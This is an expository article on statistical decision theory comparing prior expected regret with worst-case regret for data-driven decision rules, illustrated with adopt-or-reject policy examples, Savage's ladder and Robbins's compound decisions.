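# Prior expected regret and worst-case regret as criteria for judging decision rules that learn from data

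## Decision rules, priors and regret

Statistical decision theory studies how to use data to choose actions. A decision rule assigns an action to every sample that might arise, and the decision-maker fixes it before seeing any data. "Approve the drug if the trial result is significant" is a decision rule, and so is "keep whichever version of the web page drew more clicks". Because samples can mislead, someone who follows a rule will sometimes choose badly. How often this happens, and how much payoff is lost, depends on facts the decision-maker does not know. A rule's regret is the difference between the payoff from the best action given those facts and the rule's average payoff over the samples that could have come up.

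A rule's regret depends on the unknown facts, so each rule has a curve of regrets, with one value for every way the world might be. When the curves of two rules cross, as they usually do, comparing the rules requires reducing each curve to a single number. Prior expected regret (also known as Bayes regret or Bayesian regret) is the average of the curve, weighted by how probable the decision-maker thought each possibility was before seeing the data. Worst-case regret, or maximum regret, is the curve's highest value.

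### One noisy estimate, one choice

Take a planner who must adopt or reject a policy, for instance a cash-transfer programme. Adoption changes welfare by an amount θ per household, net of what the programme costs, and θ can be negative. Rejection leaves things as they are, which counts as zero. The planner does not know θ but has an estimate X from a trial. X follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean θ and a known standard error s:

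X ~ N(θ, s²)

So X is right on average and typically off by about s in either direction. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) start from this model in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* and treat the normal distribution as an approximation. In an experiment with a treated and an untreated group, the difference between the two group averages is approximately normal once the groups are large.

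The unknown θ is the state, and the set of values the planner thinks possible is the state space, Θ. A decision rule δ turns an estimate x into δ(x), which is 1 for "adopt" and 0 for "reject", or a probability in between if the planner lets a coin decide. In any one sample the payoff is θ·δ(x). Since X changes from sample to sample, so does the payoff, and the statistician Abraham Wald, who founded the theory, proposed judging a rule in each state by its mean over samples:

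U(δ, θ) = θ × (probability of adopting when the state is θ)

The oracle rule is the choice of someone who knows θ, which is to adopt if θ is positive and otherwise reject. Nobody can follow it in practice. Its payoff is max(θ, 0), and regret is the distance by which a real rule falls short:

R(δ, θ) = max(θ, 0) − U(δ, θ)

The planner can go wrong only by rejecting when θ is positive or adopting when θ is negative. Either mistake loses |θ|, so regret is |θ| times the probability of the wrong choice. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, derives the same formula for every choice between two actions.

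Regret multiplies the chance of a wrong choice by the size of the resulting loss. Ordinary significance testing conventionally limits the chance of wrongly adopting a treatment to 5% and tolerates a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting one, however large the loss. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, argues that clinicians should be less willing to accept a given error rate when the patient has more to lose.

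Regret in this technical sense is a difference between two payoffs, not an emotion. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) preferred the word "loss" because "regret" seemed to him "charged with emotion" and might suggest that the person always finds out what the right choice was.

The average in the definition of regret is over samples the planner might have drawn, most of which never occur. A guarantee about regret therefore applies to the procedure and does not establish how good the recommendation from the actual sample is, as Opocher (2026) points out in *Producing Policy Recommendations*.

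### The regret of adopting whenever the estimate is positive

The simplest rule that uses the data is "adopt if X is positive". It is an instance of the empirical success rule, which is to choose the option with the best average outcome in the sample. Its regret takes three lines to derive. Write X = θ + sZ, where Z is a standard normal error. If θ is positive, the planner errs when X falls below zero, that is when Z is less than −θ/s. If θ is negative, the planner errs when Z exceeds |θ|/s, and by the symmetry of the bell curve this has the same probability. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function,

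R(θ) = |θ| × Φ(−|θ|/s)

Suppose s is $100. At θ = 0 the planner is choosing as if by coin toss, but regret is zero because the two actions are equally good. At a true gain or loss of $25 the planner errs 40% of the time, but each error costs only $25, so regret is about $10. At $75 the error rate is 23% and regret is $17. At $150 the planner errs in fewer than 7% of samples and regret is back to $10, and at $300 errors are so rare that regret is about 40 cents. As Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026) note of the same formula in *How Much to Experiment?*, a larger effect makes each mistake more expensive but also easier to avoid. Regret eventually falls because the tail of the normal distribution shrinks much faster than |θ| grows.

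Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak regret of about 0.17s at |θ| ≈ 0.75s. Regret is therefore largest at moderate values of |θ|, which are large enough for a wrong decision to matter and small enough for a sample of this size to lead to one.

Regret also peaks at intermediate effect sizes in trials with yes-or-no outcomes. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov computed regret for a trial with 145 patients in each of two groups, where the payoff is the probability of a successful treatment. Manski reports that maximum regret was 0.01 for the empirical success rule and 0.05 for a conventional 5% test. The normal formula also gives 0.01 for the empirical success rule. With success rates near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.059, and the rule's maximum regret is 0.17 times that.

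### Averaging the curve over a prior

A prior, π, is a probability distribution over states that the planner holds before seeing the data. Prior expected regret is the average of the regret curve under π:

r(δ, π) = E_π[R(δ, θ)] = E_π[max(θ, 0)] − E_π[U(δ, θ)]

Only the last term contains δ. The term before it, the oracle's average payoff, is the same for every rule. Minimizing prior expected regret is therefore equivalent to maximizing prior expected payoff, as *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) points out for decision problems in general. A planner who has settled on a prior can ignore regret when choosing a rule.

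The arithmetic is easy to follow in the example. Keep s at $100, and let the prior be a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of $100. To have a worst case to look at as well, let the planner rule out any θ beyond $1,000 in either direction, which this prior makes all but impossible anyway. The oracle then earns $39.9 on average, and four simple rules compare like this, in dollars per household:

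| Rule | Prior expected payoff | Prior expected regret | Worst-case payoff | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt if X > 0 | 28.2 | 11.7 | −17 | 17 |
| Adopt if X > 164.5 (a 5% test) | 14.3 | 25.6 | −0.8 | 84 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 39.9 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Always adopt | 0 | 39.9 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

In every row the two prior-weighted figures add up to 39.9, so ranking the rules by one figure reverses their ranking by the other. With this prior the best rule, the Bayes rule, is "adopt if X is positive", because the planner's expected value of θ after seeing X is X/2. A more pessimistic prior centred on −$200 raises the cut-off, so the Bayes rule is to adopt only when X exceeds $200.

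Sensitivity to the prior puts many people off prior expected regret. Manski argues that planners often cannot name a distribution they believe in. Default priors exist for such cases, but researchers have not agreed on one, and the choice affects the decision.

### Taking the highest point instead

Worst-case regret needs no weights:

W(δ) = max over θ in Θ of [max(θ, 0) − U(δ, θ)]

A minimax-regret rule minimizes worst-case regret, W. Opocher suggests picturing W as the largest expected bill if the planner had to compensate everyone who got the wrong treatment for their loss.

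The oracle's payoff, max(θ, 0), cancels when rules are compared by their average regret, but not when they are compared by their worst-case regret, because it differs from state to state and so affects which state is worst. Only a negative θ can give the planner a payoff below zero, but passing up a large positive θ causes as much regret as adopting an equally large negative one. "Never adopt" therefore has the best worst-case payoff in the table but ties for the largest worst-case regret. According to Savage, the worst-case payoff and worst-case regret criteria coincide if the best available payoff is zero in every state. They pick the same rule under the weaker condition that the oracle's payoff is the same in every state.

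A planner who uses no prior must still specify which states are possible. In the adopt-or-reject example, a weak assumption is enough. Epanomeritakis and Viviano need to assume only that effects as large as 0.76 standard errors are possible, which is just enough to include the peak of the curve, and they leave the actual bound unknown.

In some problems, worst-case regret is infinite for every sample size unless the effect is bounded. Kawato and Sakaguchi study a firm or agency that tests two treatments on part of a fixed population and then gives everyone else the one that did better. Half the people in the experiment get the inferior treatment, so regret rises without limit as the effect grows. The minimax-regret sample size therefore depends on the bound. With 500 people and outcome standard deviations of 2 and 4, the minimax-regret experiment has 100 participants if the effect cannot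 exceed 1, and 24 if it can be as large as 10.

The worst-case criterion also ignores what the planner does know. Savage's example, written in the early 1950s, is an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Someone who takes the bet may lose a unit, someone who declines may miss winning one, and tossing a fair coin to decide minimises the larger of these regrets. Savage expected his readers to find the bet against obsolescence a very sound investment, and so to see that tossing a coin was silly.

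Similarly, for the planner whose pessimistic prior is centred on −$200, "never adopt" has an expected regret of about $0.85 and "adopt if X is positive" has one of about $6.20, while their worst-case regrets remain $1,000 and $17. "Never adopt" is therefore better on expected regret and "adopt if X is positive" is better on worst-case regret. The choice between them depends entirely on how much weight a θ of several hundred dollars deserves.

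Savage nonetheless thought worst-case regret was defensible in some circumstances, even for someone who, like him, believed in personal probabilities. If the minimax value is small and the alternatives risk losses many times as large, he could tell a critic who preferred another act that he knew the most he could lose by his choice, and that the critic did not know this about theirs. He thought such cases were common because gathering data is often cheap compared with what is at stake.

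### Why the worst case of regret and not of payoff

In the adopt-or-reject problem, a cautious planner who chooses the rule whose lowest expected payoff is highest will never adopt, however many households the trial enrolled and however large the estimate. Under any other rule, the planner has some chance of adopting when θ is negative, so the expected payoff is below zero in those states. "Never adopt" has a payoff of zero in every state. Manski's lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, work through the same result for a new treatment with an unknown success rate and a standard one whose rate the planner knows. As long as the new treatment might be worse, the planner who maximises the worst-case payoff keeps the standard one, even after a trial in which every patient recovered.

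In a 1951 review of Wald's book on decision functions, Savage called the worst-case payoff criterion ultra-pessimistic and pointed out that in some problems no amount of evidence could move a person who followed it. His example in *The Foundations of Statistics* is a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. If the owner uses the ladder whenever it passes a safety test, there is always some small chance that a defective ladder will pass. The expected payoff with a defective ladder is then lower than −1, which is the payoff from replacing it. An owner who follows the criterion therefore replaces the ladder whatever the test result.

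Judging by regret changes the calculation. Replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2 units, the difference between gaining 1 and losing 1. Using a defective one has a regret of 9, because the owner loses 9 units more than by replacing it. Without a test, the owner minimizes worst-case regret by using the ladder with probability 2/11, which gives a worst case of about 1.6. Following a test that is wrong 5% of the time in either direction gives a regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound. This cuts worst-case regret to less than a third of what it was, so the owner has a reason to run the test and act on the result.

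Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, showed that minimising worst-case regret does not always prevent a decision-maker from ignoring evidence. He gave an example in which a person minimising worst-case regret ignores the evidence and a person minimising worst-case loss of income does not. He also proved that, in sequential problems with two final actions, every payoff table with at least three states has some experiment that does not affect the minimax decision-maker's choice, and that the same holds for minimax regret.

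Sadler (2012) argues in *Minimax and the Value of Information* that the objection is weaker than it looks. In some problems, no experiment has any value to someone guarding against the worst payoff, but one can always construct an experiment that a person minimising worst-case regret would pay for. He adds that Bayesians also decline to pay for some relevant experiments.

Sadler's reply seems right but incomplete, because the failures can occur in quite ordinary problems. One occurs when the planner cares about a quantile of outcomes, such as the median, instead of the mean. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) tabulates some cases in which the empirical success rule and three rules that ignore the data all have a maximum regret of 0.5, although their average regrets over the states examined differ widely, from about 0 to 0.35 in one instance.

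### From Wald to Savage to Manski

Wald set out the main ideas in a 1939 paper. According to Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, it included a function weighing the seriousness of different errors, the expected loss or "risk" of a procedure, and the proposal to minimise the maximum risk. Wald rejected the Bayesian philosophy of probability but used priors freely as a mathematical device. War work helped advance the programme. In 1943 a US Navy captain complained that ordnance tests continued long after an experienced officer could see the answer, and Wald responded with a test that lets the experimenter stop as soon as the evidence is clear. In 1945 he recast the statistician's problem as a game against Nature, in which the statistician behaves as if an opponent picks the state. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved under weak conditions that minimax solutions exist,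 and he published a book of the same title in 1950.

The usual story overstates how clearly Savage departed from Wald. Wald always stated his rule in terms of what Savage calls negative income, and in conversation he described the regret version as Savage's invention. Savage had assumed the idea was Wald's until he heard Wald disclaim it. But in the problems Wald took as typical, a correct decision has zero loss. Wald's 1949 paper, for instance, discusses simple weights of 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one. In such problems the best attainable payoff is zero in every state, so loss and regret are equal.

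In the first half of his 1954 book, Savage derives personal probabilities and the maximisation of expected utility from axioms about preference. In the second half, he tries to use the minimax rule to justify the standard methods of statistics, but by 1961 he was calling the minimax theory an acknowledged failure.

Interest in the approach faded over the following decades, except among Bayesians. Manski attributes this partly to the difficulty of the mathematics and partly to statisticians' shift from decisions to inference. He revived the approach in 2004 with a paper on how a planner should use trial data to assign treatments, in which he judged rules by maximum regret. According to Opocher, most of the econometric theory of policy choice since then has taken the same minimax approach. In the standard trial, which compares a known status quo with an innovation that might have any success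 rate, the minimax-regret rule is very nearly the empirical success rule.

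## The oracle rule and the Bayes rule as points of comparison

A rule can have a large prior expected regret because the sample is too noisy to show which action is better, or because the rule makes poor use of the sample. Comparing the rule with the oracle does not separate these causes, because the oracle knows θ and no rule based on data can match it in every state. Adding the Bayes rule to the comparison does separate them, because the Bayes rule makes the best use of the sample that a planner with a given prior could make. Write δ_π for the Bayes rule under the prior π. Adding and subtracting its payoff gives

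r(δ, π) = (E_π[max(θ, 0)] − E_π[U(δ_π, θ)]) + (E_π[U(δ_π, θ)] − E_π[U(δ, θ)])

The first bracket is the expected regret due to what the planner cannot yet learn from the data. It does not contain δ, so it is the same for every rule. The second bracket is the rule's avoidable expected regret, which is zero for the Bayes rule and never negative for any other.

### The two parts in a worked example

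Payoffs here are in units of the estimate's standard error, so one unit is $100 in the earlier example. The planner's prior for θ is normal with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so the planner thinks the policy has a 16% chance of doing good.

After the trial, the planner's expected value of θ is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior has a precision of 4 and the estimate a precision of 1, so

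E[θ | X] = (4 × (−0.5) + 1 × X) / 5 = (X − 2) / 5

This is positive only if X exceeds 2, and so the Bayes rule is to adopt only then.

The payoffs follow from the formula for the average positive part of a normal quantity. If the quantity has mean m and standard deviation τ, this average is τφ(m/τ) + mΦ(m/τ), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. For the oracle, m is −0.5 and τ is 0.5, so the payoff is 0.5 × 0.2420 − 0.5 × 0.1587 = 0.0417.

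The Bayes rule earns the planner's updated expectation, (X − 2)/5, when that is positive and zero otherwise. With both uncertainty about θ and sampling error included, X has mean −0.5 and variance 1.25, so the updated expectation has mean −0.5 and variance 1.25/25 = 0.05. The same formula then gives a payoff of 0.0010.

The rule "adopt if X is positive" adopts in 32.7% of trials. The average X in those trials is 0.73, so the average θ is (0.73 − 2)/5 = −0.25. The rule's payoff is 0.327 × (−0.253) = −0.083.

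| Rule | Prior expected payoff | What the data cannot tell | Waste | Prior expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt if X > 2 (Bayes rule) | 0.0010 | 0.0407 | 0 | 0.0407 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0.0407 | 0.0010 | 0.0417 |
| Adopt if X > 0 | −0.0830 | 0.0407 | 0.0839 | 0.1246 |

"Adopt if X is positive" has three times the prior expected regret of ignoring the trial, and the Bayes rule avoids two-thirds of that regret. The Bayes rule is barely better than ignoring the trial, since it adopts in only 1.3% of samples. The trial is too small to matter much to a planner with this prior. Under the worst-case criterion, the ranking of the two data-based rules reverses, because the largest regret is 0.17 for "adopt if X is positive" and about 1.05 for the Bayes rule.

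A larger trial reduces both parts of the regret, but not equally. With four times as many households, the standard error halves to 0.5 and the Bayes cut-off drops from 2 to 0.5. The Bayes rule's regret, which is due to the limits of the data, falls from 0.041 to 0.029. The extra regret from using "adopt if X is positive" instead falls from 0.084 to 0.023. That rule's total regret is then 0.052, still more than the 0.042 from never adopting.

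### The value of perfect information

The first bracket can also be read as a value of information. *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017) defines the expected value of perfect information as the expected loss of the best decision on current knowledge minus the expected loss of the decision the planner would make knowing the truth. Before the trial the planner would reject and get zero, so perfect information is worth 0.0417. The paper defines the expected value of sample information as the loss a planner expects to avoid by collecting a particular dataset, which for this trial is 0.0010. The difference, 0.0407, is the value that perfect information would still have, on average, after the trial.

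The value of perfect information is an upper bound on the gain from any new data, so a planner can compute it first and drop any proposed study that would cost more. In the example, the trial captures about 2% of this value. If X is −0.5, as the planner expected, learning θ exactly would still be worth 0.030. If X is 2, so that the two actions look equally good, it would be worth 0.178.

When several unknown quantities matter, planners can calculate the value of perfect information about one of them at a time to see which is worth researching. Jackson and colleagues do this for a model of HIV prevalence among men who have sex with men in London, which combines surveys, registers and expert beliefs. The decision is which single estimate to choose, judged by squared error, so the value of perfect information about the quantity being estimated is its variance.

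Regret equals the value of perfect information when the planner has no data. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) writes this value, also called Bayesian regret, as E[max f] − max E[f], the average payoff from taking the best action in each state minus the highest average payoff of any single action. *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026) explains that knowing the state has no value if the best action is always the same, and more value the more closely the best action follows the state. The paper proves that regret cannot exceed the covariance between the state and the best action (with the sign reversed, since it works with costs). In the example, the covariance between θ and the oracle's action is 0.121, while the value of perfect information is 0.042. The two would be equal if the prior were centred on zero.

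Park and Lee (2026), in *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems*, study problems with finitely many states and actions. If one action is best in every state, the Bayes rule has no regret with any amount of data, because the planner can simply take that action. Otherwise, when the states are what they call incompatible, its regret falls exponentially as observations accumulate, at a rate that does not depend on the prior.

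### When the benchmark changes the ranking

Lim and Park write both worst-case criteria in the form c(θ) − U(δ, θ). The benchmark c(θ) is zero for worst-case payoff and the best payoff attainable in state θ for worst-case regret. With a single prior, the average benchmark is the same for every rule, so it does not affect the ranking. In a worst-case ranking, the benchmark helps determine which state is worst, which is why "never adopt" does well on payoff and badly on regret.

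The benchmark also matters if the planner is unsure which of several priors to use. Suppose a second adviser's prior has mean +0.5 and the same standard deviation. The oracle's average payoff is then 0.042 under the first prior and 0.542 under the second. "Never adopt" has a payoff of zero under both, while "adopt if X is positive" averages −0.083 and 0.417. A planner who judges each rule by the lower of its two average payoffs chooses "never adopt". A planner who judges each rule by the higher of its two prior expected regrets chooses "adopt if X is positive", because its regret is 0.125 under both priors, while the regret of "never adopt" is 0.042 under the first and 0.542 under the second. "Never adopt" has high regret under the second prior only because the oracle's payoff is so high there.

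### The best rule within a restricted class

Many planners are not allowed to use every possible rule. An agency might have to treat everyone below some income limit or none of them, or to approve drugs by a cut-off on a test statistic. The analyst is not at fault for following such restrictions, so economists who study these problems often replace the oracle with the best policy in the permitted set. Opocher reviews the results for restricted and unrestricted policy sets separately.

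Suppose regulations require the planner in the example to adopt if X exceeds some cut-off between 0 and 1. The best permitted cut-off is then 1, the closest to 2, and its payoff is −0.009. The regret of "adopt if X is positive" now has three parts:

- 0.041 for what the data cannot tell,
- 0.010 for the regulation,
- 0.074 for choosing the wrong permitted cut-off.

This benchmark is useful for judging an analyst, who is responsible only for the last part. But "adopt if X exceeds 1" has zero regret against it and still does worse than never adopting. A report that gave only this regret would not show that the regulation itself makes the trial harmful.

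The restriction can also change a worst-case recommendation. Among cut-offs from 0 to 1, a cut-off of 0 has the lowest worst-case regret against the oracle, but a cut-off of about 0.3 has the lowest worst-case regret against the best cut-off in the range. A cut-off of 0 is the best permitted choice for every positive θ, so it has regret against the best permitted cut-off only when θ is negative, and a somewhat higher cut-off reduces that regret.

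The choice of comparison rule can affect a reported score, as a simulation by Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) in *Compound Selection Decisions* shows. Each rule used noisy estimates for 1,500 units to select those with positive true effects. The average payoff was 0.201 for selecting every unit with a positive estimate, 0.267 for their method, 0.278 for the best rule in the class they restricted themselves to, and 0.295 for the Bayes rule that knows how the effects arose. They report that their method closes 86% of the gap between the simple rule and the best rule in the class. It closes 70% of the gap between the simple rule and the Bayes rule.

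### Robbins's many small decisions

In 1950 Herbert Robbins presented a problem in which the Bayes rule is a sensible benchmark even for someone who rejects priors. A planner faces many separate decisions, such as whether to approve each of a thousand unrelated products. Each true effect is either +1 or −1, and the planner has one estimate of each, with a standard error of 1. Wrongly approving or wrongly rejecting a product gives a regret of 1, so average regret against the oracle is the share of wrong decisions.

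The planner can consider each decision separately and approve whenever the estimate is positive. This rule gives the wrong decision 15.9% of the time whatever the true effects are, and Chen and colleagues note that it is the minimax-regret rule.

Suppose, though, that the planner knows that a share ρ of the effects are +1. An estimate y is then more likely to come from a good product than a bad one if ρφ(y − 1) exceeds (1 − ρ)φ(y + 1). The ratio of the two bell curves is e^(2y), so the best rule is to approve if

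y > ½ log((1 − ρ)/ρ)

| Share of effects that are +1 | Best cut-off | Errors with the best cut-off | Errors with a cut-off of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 30% | 0.42 | 13.9% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 7.0% | 15.9% |

The planner does not know ρ but can estimate it, because the average effect on the list is 2ρ − 1 and the average of all the estimates will be close to that. Plugging the estimated share into the formula gives a rule that uses the other products' results to decide about each one, even though the trials are independent. With a thousand products, estimating ρ raises the error rate by roughly 0.04 percentage points when half the effects are +1 and 0.05 points when a tenth are. This rule is very slightly worse than the minimax rule in the minimax rule's best case, but makes less than half as many errors when good products are rare. When only 10% of the products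 are good, the minimax rule has a negative average payoff, so the planner would do better to reject everything than to use it.

The two rules differ so much because the minimax rule guards against an even split, the least favourable prior in this problem, where even the best cut-off has its highest regret. The data from a single decision cannot rule out that split, but a thousand estimates easily can.

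This rule beats the minimax rule only if we accept the average over the list as the goal. If good products are rare, it rejects 54% of them, while the minimax rule rejects 16%. The makers of the good products would have a reasonable complaint that the average does not reflect.

Chen and colleagues use this example to separate three kinds of regret that are easy to confuse. The minimax rule has the lowest worst-case regret against the oracle for each product. Its regret against the best single cut-off for the whole list does not shrink as the list grows, and stays at 8.9 percentage points when the share is 10%. Their own method uses the same data to estimate the payoff of each possible cut-off, and chooses the cut-off with the highest estimate. Its regret against the best cut-off goes to zero as the list grows, but its worst-case regret against the oracle need not be the lowest for a list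 of any given length. The third kind of regret compares a rule with the Bayes rule that knows the distribution of the true effects, and averages over draws from that distribution.

### Empirical Bayes and the oracle that knows the prior

Five years later, Robbins generalised the example into the approach now called empirical Bayes, in which the statistician estimates the prior from many similar problems. He called this an attempt to "lift ourselves by our own bootstraps." Zhang (2003), in *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods*, gives the identity that justifies the approach. If a planner applies the same function to every estimate on a list, the average loss over the list equals the expected loss in a single problem whose prior is the actual distribution of the true effects on the list. This prior describes the list, so nobody has to hold it as a belief.

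Sometimes the statistician can skip estimating the prior. Zhang's example is a pool of drivers whose accidents follow a Poisson distribution, each with their own unknown rate. Robbins's method predicts next year's total accidents among drivers who had none this year, using the number of drivers who had exactly one. Using each driver's own record as the estimate would give a prediction of zero.

The usual benchmark in this literature is the Bayes rule computed from the true distribution of effects. *Sharp regret-Hellinger bounds for Gaussian empirical Bayes via polynomial approximation* (2026) calls it the oracle Bayes rule and defines regret as the excess loss over it. In the two-part split, this regret is the second bracket alone, with the true distribution as the prior. It measures only the extra loss from having to learn the prior, so it is a good test of a method for learning the prior.

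A method can do well on this test only if its model can represent the true distribution. *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) proves that its method's regret goes to zero as the number of experiments grows, when the true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The effects in Robbins's example are not normally distributed, since each is either +1 or −1. If a tenth of them are +1, a planner who fits a normal prior to a long list will estimate a mean of −0.8 and a variance of 0.36, and so approve only if the estimate exceeds 2.2. That planner errs 9.0% of the time, compared with 7.0% at the best cut-off. More data will not correct this, because the fitted prior already has the right mean and variance but has the wrong shape.

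The James–Stein estimator pulls noisy averages towards a common point. With three or more averages, it has a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. But Zhang points out that on long lists it matches the ideal Bayes rule only if the true values are close to normally distributed, or if the ideal rule does no better than the raw averages.

There can be more than one Bayes rule for the same known prior. *Empirical Bayes for correlated Gaussian sequence model* (2026) considers estimates whose errors are correlated in pairs. One oracle uses the prior and treats each estimate separately. A stronger one also uses the other estimate in the pair, which carries information about the shared error. When the effects and errors have variance 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the two oracles have average squared errors of 0.50 and 0.40. A method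 that treats estimates separately can have almost no regret against the first oracle, but it will always do worse than the second.

A planner could apply one function to every estimate, or could use any rule that does not depend on how the problems are numbered. The second set of rules is larger, so its best member is a tougher benchmark, as *Function estimation in the empirical Bayes setting* (2026) points out. The gap between the two benchmarks is often small when the errors are independent. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026) shows that if the true values lie within a fixed range, the best rules of the two kinds differ in average loss by at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of problems.

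A low regret against the oracle Bayes rule is also unimpressive if that rule hardly improves on a trivial one. *Empirical Bayes linear regression in high dimensions* (2026) studies regressions with very many coefficients. Statisticians can learn the distribution of these coefficients from a sample much smaller than their number. But with so little data, even the Bayes rule based on the true distribution generally does little better than a trivial estimate, so the paper treats regret as meaningful only for larger samples. In the worked example, too, "never adopt" wastes only 0.001, although its planner has learned nothing.

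### Unnamed benchmarks

Authors use the term "Bayes regret" for shortfalls from different benchmarks. Lim and Park use it for the average shortfall from the oracle who knows θ, which is 0.125 for "adopt if X is positive" in the worked example. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) uses it for the shortfall from the Bayes rule that knows the prior, and describes it as the statistical cost of estimating that prior. By that definition, the same rule's Bayes regret is 0.084. The Bayes rule has a Bayes regret of 0.041 by the first definition and zero by the second.

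Ratios of regret are especially sensitive to the point of comparison. When regret is measured against the oracle, "adopt if X is positive" has three times the regret of the Bayes rule, but the ratio is undefined when regret is measured against the Bayes rule, whose own regret is then zero. A large ratio against the oracle is informative only if the reader also knows the absolute figures. This applies to work such as *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026), which compares the regret of plug-in and Bayes rules for setting interest rates.

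Reporting a rule's distance from a default as well as from an ideal avoids much of the trouble. *Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (2026) does this for experimental designs based on earlier studies. It measures how far each design falls short of the one a planner would choose knowing the true distribution of effects, and how much that ideal design gains over one that ignores past evidence, such as an equal split of the sample. In the worked example, the default would be never to adopt, and the ideal would be the oracle, which is 0.042 higher. The Bayes rule covers about 2% of that gap, and "adopt if X is positive" falls below the default by twice the gap.

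## Exact results for a fixed sample

A planner with a prior can find the Bayes rule separately for each possible sample, by updating the prior and choosing the action with the higher expected payoff. The minimax-regret rule is harder to find because the worst state depends on the rule, and a change that lowers regret in one state usually raises it in another. For some problems with a fixed sample, statisticians have found the exact minimax-regret rule without a large-sample approximation. Most of the proofs use the same method, which also shows how prior expected regret and worst-case regret are related.

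### A game against Nature

The method builds on Wald's idea of treating the decision as a game against Nature. The planner picks a rule δ, and Nature picks a prior π over states. The planner tries to minimize the prior expected regret, r(δ, π), while Nature tries to maximize it. The method doesn't assume that the world is hostile, because the opponent is only a device for finding the rule.

A maximum is never below an average, so W(δ) ≥ r(δ, π) for every rule and every prior. The Bayes rule δ_π has the lowest expected regret under π, so r(δ, π) ≥ r(δ_π, π). Putting the two together,

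W(δ) ≥ r(δ_π, π)

So the expected regret of any Bayes rule, under its own prior, is a lower bound on the worst-case regret of every rule.

Suppose someone guesses a prior π* and finds that its Bayes rule δ* has no more regret in any state than it has on average under π*. The worst-case regret of δ*, W(δ*), then equals the lower bound, so δ* is a minimax-regret rule. The prior π* is least favourable, because under any other prior the planner could use δ* and expect no more regret than W(δ*). The guess works only if the regret of δ* is at its maximum in every state to which π* gives weight.

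The minimax-regret rule found this way is therefore also a Bayes rule, and the two criteria differ in where the prior comes from. Prior expected regret uses a prior based on the planner's beliefs about the policy, while worst-case regret uses the least favourable prior, which is the one that makes the problem hardest. Lim and Park point out that the least favourable prior depends on the criterion and on the set of rules available, and that it need not represent anybody's beliefs. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024), which is about whom to enrol in a trial, notes that a decision-maker with real information about the effects may prefer to use their own prior.

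### The normal example

In the adopt-or-reject problem with the estimate's standard error s equal to 1, a natural guess for Nature's prior puts half the weight on θ = a and half on θ = −a, for some a > 0. An estimate x is e^(2ax) times as likely under a as under −a, so it is more likely under a exactly when x is positive. Since the possible gain and loss are the same size, the Bayes rule is to adopt if X is positive, whatever the value of a.

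The regret of this rule is aΦ(−a) at both points. The proof requires both points to be at the peak of the regret curve, where a is 0.75 and regret is 0.17. "Adopt if X is positive" is therefore a minimax-regret rule, and no rule can have a worst-case regret below 0.17 standard errors.

Any other value of a would be worse for Nature, because the regret curve is lower there. If Nature put all the weight on positive values of θ, the planner could always adopt and have no regret, so Nature has to put weight on both positive and negative values.

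With a standard error of $100, the minimax-regret planner acts like someone who is certain that the programme either gains or loses $75 per household and thinks the two equally likely. If the trial had enrolled four times as many households, the planner would act as if certain of a gain or loss of $37.50, whereas a sincere belief about the programme would not depend on the size of the trial.

The planner with the pessimistic prior from the previous section (mean −0.5, standard deviation 0.5) adopts only if X exceeds 2. When θ is positive, this rule's regret is θΦ(2 − θ). Regret peaks at θ ≈ 1.67, where the planner wrongly rejects in 63% of samples.

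| Rule | Expected regret under the least favourable prior | Worst-case regret | Worst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt if X > 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | θ = ±0.75 |
| Adopt if X > 2 | 0.34 | 1.05 | θ = 1.67 |

The higher cut-off has six times the lower one's worst-case regret but a third of its expected regret under the planner's prior.

The higher cut-off still does poorly on the worst-case criterion if the planner excludes gains that are very unlikely under their prior. The planner could reasonably exclude gains of 1.67 or more, which have a prior probability of about seven in a million. But even if they rule out every gain above 0.5, the worst-case regret of the higher cut-off is still 0.47. It falls below 0.17 only if they rule out gains above about 0.18, which have a prior probability of 9%.

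### A trial with one patient

Sometimes the planner's equilibrium rule is random. Suppose the standard treatment cures 25% of patients, and doctors have tried a new treatment, with unknown cure rate μ, on a single patient. If the patient recovers, the planner adopts the new treatment. If not, the planner adopts it with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Under the empirical success rule, the planner rejects the new treatment if the trial patient does not recover. Regret is highest when the new treatment's recovery rate, μ, is 0.625. The treatment would then cure an extra 37.5% of patients, but the planner has a 37.5% chance of rejecting it, so regret is 0.375 × 0.375 ≈ 0.14.

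Adopting with probability 0.36 after a failure lowers the maximum regret to 0.09. If μ is 0.625, regret is 0.14 × 0.64 = 0.09. If μ is 0, adopting is a mistake that loses 0.25, so regret is 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09. Regret is lower in every other state.

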